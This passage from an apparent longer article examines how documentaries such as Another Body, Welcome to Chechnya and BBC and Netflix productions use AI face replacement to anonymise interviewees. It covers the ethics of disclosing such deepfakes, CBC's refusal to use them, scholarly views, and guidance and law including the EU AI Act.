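The Film Stage took the opposite view and praised the film for its openness. Its critic compared it with *Roadrunner*, Morgan Neville's documentary about the late chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, which drew criticism because Neville used an AI version of Bourdain's voice without telling the audience. Viewers of *Roadrunner* took the artificial delivery as evidence of how Bourdain had spoken, whereas *Another Body* replaces Taylor's face but, by the directors' account, keeps Taylor's own delivery. Taylor was also alive to agree to the alteration.

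The comparison favours Compton and Hamlyn on faces. But if they also replaced the women's voices without telling viewers, they did something close to what critics blamed Neville for, although they had the women's permission and a much better reason.

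## Face replacement in other documentaries and the rules for it

Hamlyn has predicted that face replacement "could be revolutionary" in documentary and video journalism. David France, the director of *Welcome to Chechnya*, had already called it "the first significant new tool for documentary filmmakers in decades" in 2020, as quoted in Thomson's *Digital Disguise*. Since then a handful of documentaries have used it, several with help from the same small company, and Canada's public broadcaster has ruled it out for confidential sources.

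### *Welcome to Chechnya* and the films that followed

France promised the gay and lesbian Chechens in his film a disguise that would fool even their mothers, before he knew how to make one. His team first tried cartoon-like animation and filters that enlarged people's noses, but these exaggerated the features a family would know best. Snapchat-style masks and glasses either failed to hide people or looked too silly for the film's subject matter.

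France and his team eventually considered putting one person's face over another's. He asked several visual effects supervisors about it, and Ryan Laney and his partner Johnny Han produced an example that showed it could work. Thomson counts 22 people who needed protection, though Laney told befores & afters there were 23. France recruited LGBTQ activists in New York and California to lend their faces, choosing them from their Instagram pages. Over six days in a Brooklyn studio, nine cameras filmed each activist from different angles while the crew recreated the lighting of the original scenes. "Anya", for example, appears under the fluorescent lights of a Burger King, in daylight and on a dark plane, so the activist who lent her a face had to sit under matching lighting for each. Other volunteers re-recorded the voices, because electronically altered ones "just sounded like machines".

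Artists then checked the new faces frame by frame. Kaufman, in *Welcome to Chechnya*, reports that Laney let them make technical corrections, such as to colour and tracking, but not creative ones. This is a good rule for anyone who claims, as Hamlyn does, that a face veil carries real emotion, because an artist free to improve a face might also change its expression. Compton and Hamlyn do not seem to have said whether their artist followed a similar rule.

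France also told his audience about the face replacement much sooner than Compton and Hamlyn did. Text at the start explains that people fleeing for their lives are digitally disguised, and each disguised face has a soft halo around it. Laney exaggerated the effect in roughly the first 20 shots, and an editor cut some dialogue there so that viewers would look at the faces instead of reading subtitles. Most of the activists who run the escape network appear without a veil, so the halo also shows who is in the most danger. At a press conference later in the film, one man's veil dissolves to reveal his real face.

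Laney's company, Teus Media, later offered the treatment to other filmmakers. The company says it disguised four young people in about 20 minutes of interviews for the BBC's *Hong Kong's Fight for Freedom* (2022), about the 2019 protests. BBC Select's *Young Hongkongers resort to violence to defend their way of life* mentions the use of AI in describing the series. Teus Media also worked on *Faceless*, another film about young people in Hong Kong, and on *Into the Deep*, about people close to a Danish inventor who murdered a journalist. In *Into the Deep*, it added a painterly effect to the halo, which made the alteration easier to notice.

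The BBC used a different effects company for *I'm an Alcoholic: Inside Recovery*, which it broadcast in December 2022. Alcoholics Anonymous asks members not to reveal their identity outside its meetings, and three of them agreed to be interviewed with new faces. Pamela Gordon, the executive producer, told Broadcast that a blur would have implied they had done something wrong. According to the BBC's account in Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), a narrator explains the deepfakes at the beginning, and a caption reads "Faces have been digitally altered" whenever an interviewee appears. One of the three also tells viewers why he or she wanted the disguise.

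The most prominent recent case is Netflix's *The Investigation of Lucy Letby* (2026), about a British nurse convicted of murdering seven babies. It disguises "Sarah", the mother of one victim, and "Maisie", a friend of Letby's. According to LADbible, the film opens with a disclaimer that some contributors' names, appearances and voices have been altered. PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* (2026) adds that a "digitally anonymized" label appears on screen with both women.

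Netflix told viewers more than *Another Body* does, and earlier, but still faced a backlash. IBTimes UK's *Netflix's Lucy Letby Doc Sparks Outrage Over AI Usage* asked whether the women's words were direct quotes or "AI-prompted reconstructions". The disclaimer leaves this unclear, just as Taylor's reveal leaves viewers unsure about the voices. The backlash suggests that an early, honest label is not enough to make an audience comfortable, though it may have had as much to do with AI's unpopularity, or with a bitterly disputed conviction, as with the disguise itself.

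### Why the technique has spread slowly

Early face replacement took a lot of work. Kaufman says the research and labour for *Welcome to Chechnya* took almost a year and covered more than 400 shots and over an hour of screen time. Replacement faces sometimes slid off people and onto a plant. Shots in which someone turned away from the camera took the most work, because the software lost track of the face.

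The Alcoholics Anonymous film was simpler but still awkward to schedule. The crew had to film all three interviews and the replacement faces on the same day under identical conditions, early in the production, before the filmmakers knew everything they wanted to ask. One man's beard was also difficult because it had no sharp edge for the software to learn. The BBC says that the face swaps added to the budget, though it does not give a sum, and that telling the audience about them cost nothing extra.

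A reporter with a deadline that evening could hardly have worked this way, so Hamlyn's prediction is weaker for video journalism. But face swapping has become much faster and cheaper since 2022, so time and cost are smaller obstacles than they were. Some who used the technique were also wary of it. Gordon told Broadcast that she would "hate it" if filmmakers turned to deepfakes "as a default", because a documentary loses something when its makers always choose the easy way to film a difficult story. The BBC worried that if replacing faces was easy, it might give anonymity to people whom it should press harder to speak openly.

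Other filmmakers have used deepfakes for the opposite purpose, to make a person recognisable. *Gerry Anderson: A Life Uncharted* (2022) puts the face of the late creator of *Thunderbirds* on an actor who mouths along to old recordings of him. The distributor's contract required at least ten minutes of deepfake footage. Three performers turned the job down before the director found one who would take it, partly because nobody could say whether it counted as acting or how much it should pay.

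Face replacement has let some people testify who would otherwise have stayed silent or had their faces blurred. It has not replaced blurring, however, so "revolutionary" is too strong a description so far.

### How well a new face protects someone

Kaufman reports that, besides using the veil, France's team removed clothing and jewellery that could identify people, and even kitchen and bathroom products in safe houses outside Russia that might have revealed the country. The editors worked on computers that had never been online, and someone delivered the footage to Laney by hand. The footage needed this protection because a face swap starts from a clear recording of the real face, so anyone who stole that recording could see the person undisguised.

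The BBC's editorial guidelines say that anyone hiding a person's identity should thoroughly blur or obscure both the face and the hair. Face-swap tools usually replace only the face, so a distinctive haircut can still identify someone unless it is changed separately. The same is true of voice, hands, build and walk. Taylor's walk matters less than it might in another film because she spends much of this one sitting in front of a camera.

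Better software can't remove every risk of recognition. The directors want the veil to preserve the way Taylor smiles, hesitates and tilts her head, but her friends know her partly by those habits, so a more faithful veil gives them more to recognise. They may also recognise her from what happened to her, whatever face she wears. People can also notice a resemblance that recognition software misses, as *PerFace* warned.

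A face veil therefore protects people much better from strangers than from those who know them. This suits Taylor, because the directors mainly feared harassment by a mob on 4chan. France's subjects also had to hide from their families, some of whom might have killed them, so he required that even their mothers not recognize them. Neither he nor Laney describes testing the veils on anyone who knew the subjects. The Dartmouth study provides no evidence about recognition, because the students who judged the faces had never met the subjects.

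### Why CBC refused

CBC News in Canada considered a similar disguise for a man who had lost tens of thousands of dollars in a romance scam and had not told his family or friends. Its producers found software that could turn footage of him into a virtual man of about the same age, with a different voice but the same tone and emotion. They liked it for much the same reason Hamlyn did, but the broadcaster's standards office rejected it.

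The office gave its reasons in Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024). It did not know what the software company would do with the original video, and it could not rule out that the virtual man would happen to look like a real person. It was also reluctant to create fake identities at all. Even viewers who know the face is artificial will form an impression of the man's personality from it, and that impression may be wrong.

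*Another Body* deals with the risk of a chance resemblance by using a real person who agreed to have their face used. Hiring a deepfake artist directly may also reduce the risk to the footage, depending on how the artist stores it. The objection about personality is harder to answer. Viewers judge people by their faces, and a blur gives them less to judge. Taylor's face actor may look more confident, younger or more sympathetic than Taylor, and viewers can't correct for the difference. The BBC raised the same worry about attractiveness and asked whether changing someone's race would ever be acceptable.

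CBC's argument that viewers would be misled is weaker. It feared that too few people understood synthetic media for a label to work, but acknowledged that it had no data on this. The BBC, which made the opposite decision, had no data either. It had not studied what its audience thought of the face swaps or whether people understood the captions. CBC has since barred its newsroom from using AI to give confidential sources a new face or voice, a rule under which it could not have made *Another Body*. The newsroom is limited to blurring, silhouette and voice modulation.

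### What scholars have said

Academic work on face veils has concentrated on David France's *Welcome to Chechnya*. *Preserving Anonymity* (Gramigna, 2024), a study from the University of Turin, uses the film as its only case and does not discuss *Another Body*. *Deepfakes and the Ethics of Visibility in Welcome to Chechnya* (Murakami, 2025) also focuses on France's film.

Gramigna objects that dictionaries and scholars often define deepfakes as deceptive or malicious, which excludes those made openly and for a good purpose. Gramigna proposes two distinctions. A deepfake may be malicious or benign, depending on its maker's intent, and covert or overt, depending on whether the audience knows about it. The face replacement in *Welcome to Chechnya* is benign and overt, a kind of "digital camouflage". This puts Gramigna closer to Hamlyn than to Laney, who treats deepfakes as non-consensual by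 definition.

*Another Body* fits this scheme less neatly. The directors' purpose is benign throughout, but their deepfake is covert for the first fifteen minutes and overt after that. Clips can also circulate without the film's explanation, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular viewer knows about the disguise than to classify the whole film as covert or overt.

Gramigna also borrows a distinction from the French philosopher Hubert Damisch but could have developed it further. Someone who goes incognito hides who she is without pretending to be anyone else, whereas a disguise gives her another identity. By this distinction, a blur makes Taylor incognito, while a face veil disguises her. This is close to CBC's objection to fake identities and is a reason to think a veil needs more explanation than a blur.

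Gramigna calls the veil "effective", but the study's evidence for this comes largely from interviews with the filmmakers and from the Dartmouth experiment, which France helped write up. The study reports that students in that experiment found the full face swap less unsettling than the unaltered face. The swap averaged 33.2 on a scale where higher numbers meant more unsettling, compared with 41.1 for the unaltered face, 48.7 for the version with the real eyes and 49.4 for the cartoon.

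Laney told befores & afters that he thought this happened because viewers worried more about a person whose real face they could see, since that person seemed to be at risk. If he's right, the veil avoided the uncanny valley but also reduced the fear that France wanted his audience to share. The gap was only about eight points and individual ratings varied widely, so the loss may be small. Even a small loss would conflict with Hamlyn's claim that the emotion comes through intact.

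### Guidance and law

The best-known guidance comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that launched a voluntary framework for synthetic media in February 2023, a few weeks before *Another Body* premiered. The organisation asks creators to tell audiences what they have generated or altered, above all where people would see the material differently if they knew. That condition clearly applies to *Another Body*, since the reveal is powerful because it changes how viewers see Taylor's face.

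In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) drew on the experience of eleven organisations that had applied the framework. They concluded that creative works should also carry labels, but that the labels should not spoil the work. Their example was the halo in *Welcome to Chechnya*, which forms part of the film. Compton and Hamlyn could argue that Taylor's own explanation does too. *Another Body* therefore seems to meet the framework on consent, at least by the directors' account, and on disclosure, though late. It would not meet the BBC's practice of explaining the face replacement at the start and labelling every appearance.

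The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary producers who work with archive material, published guidelines on generative AI in 2024. The group asks filmmakers to be open with audiences about using it and to take special care when simulating real people. Its main concern was invented footage that viewers might mistake for a historical record. Taylor's diaries differ because they are a real record with a synthetic face. *Another Body* tells viewers about the face, but if the directors also replaced the voices, they would have to disclose that too to be open with audiences.

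Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial or manipulated. Its definition of a deepfake covers material that resembles existing people or events and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing face veil seems to fit, even though everyone involved has agreed to it, because consent is not part of the definition.

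There is a partial exception for an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", which a documentary like *Another Body* could probably claim. The makers of such a work must still disclose that the deepfake exists, but may do so in a way that does not hamper people's enjoyment. However, the same article says people must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content. The exception clearly relaxes how a filmmaker discloses a deepfake, but it is much less clear that she can wait fifteen minutes to do so.

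*Another Body* came out three years before the duty applied, so the directors did not break it. A filmmaker who copied their structure for a European release today would take a legal risk. An opening card saying that AI has altered some of the faces, without saying whose, could reduce that risk, but it would spoil part of the surprise.
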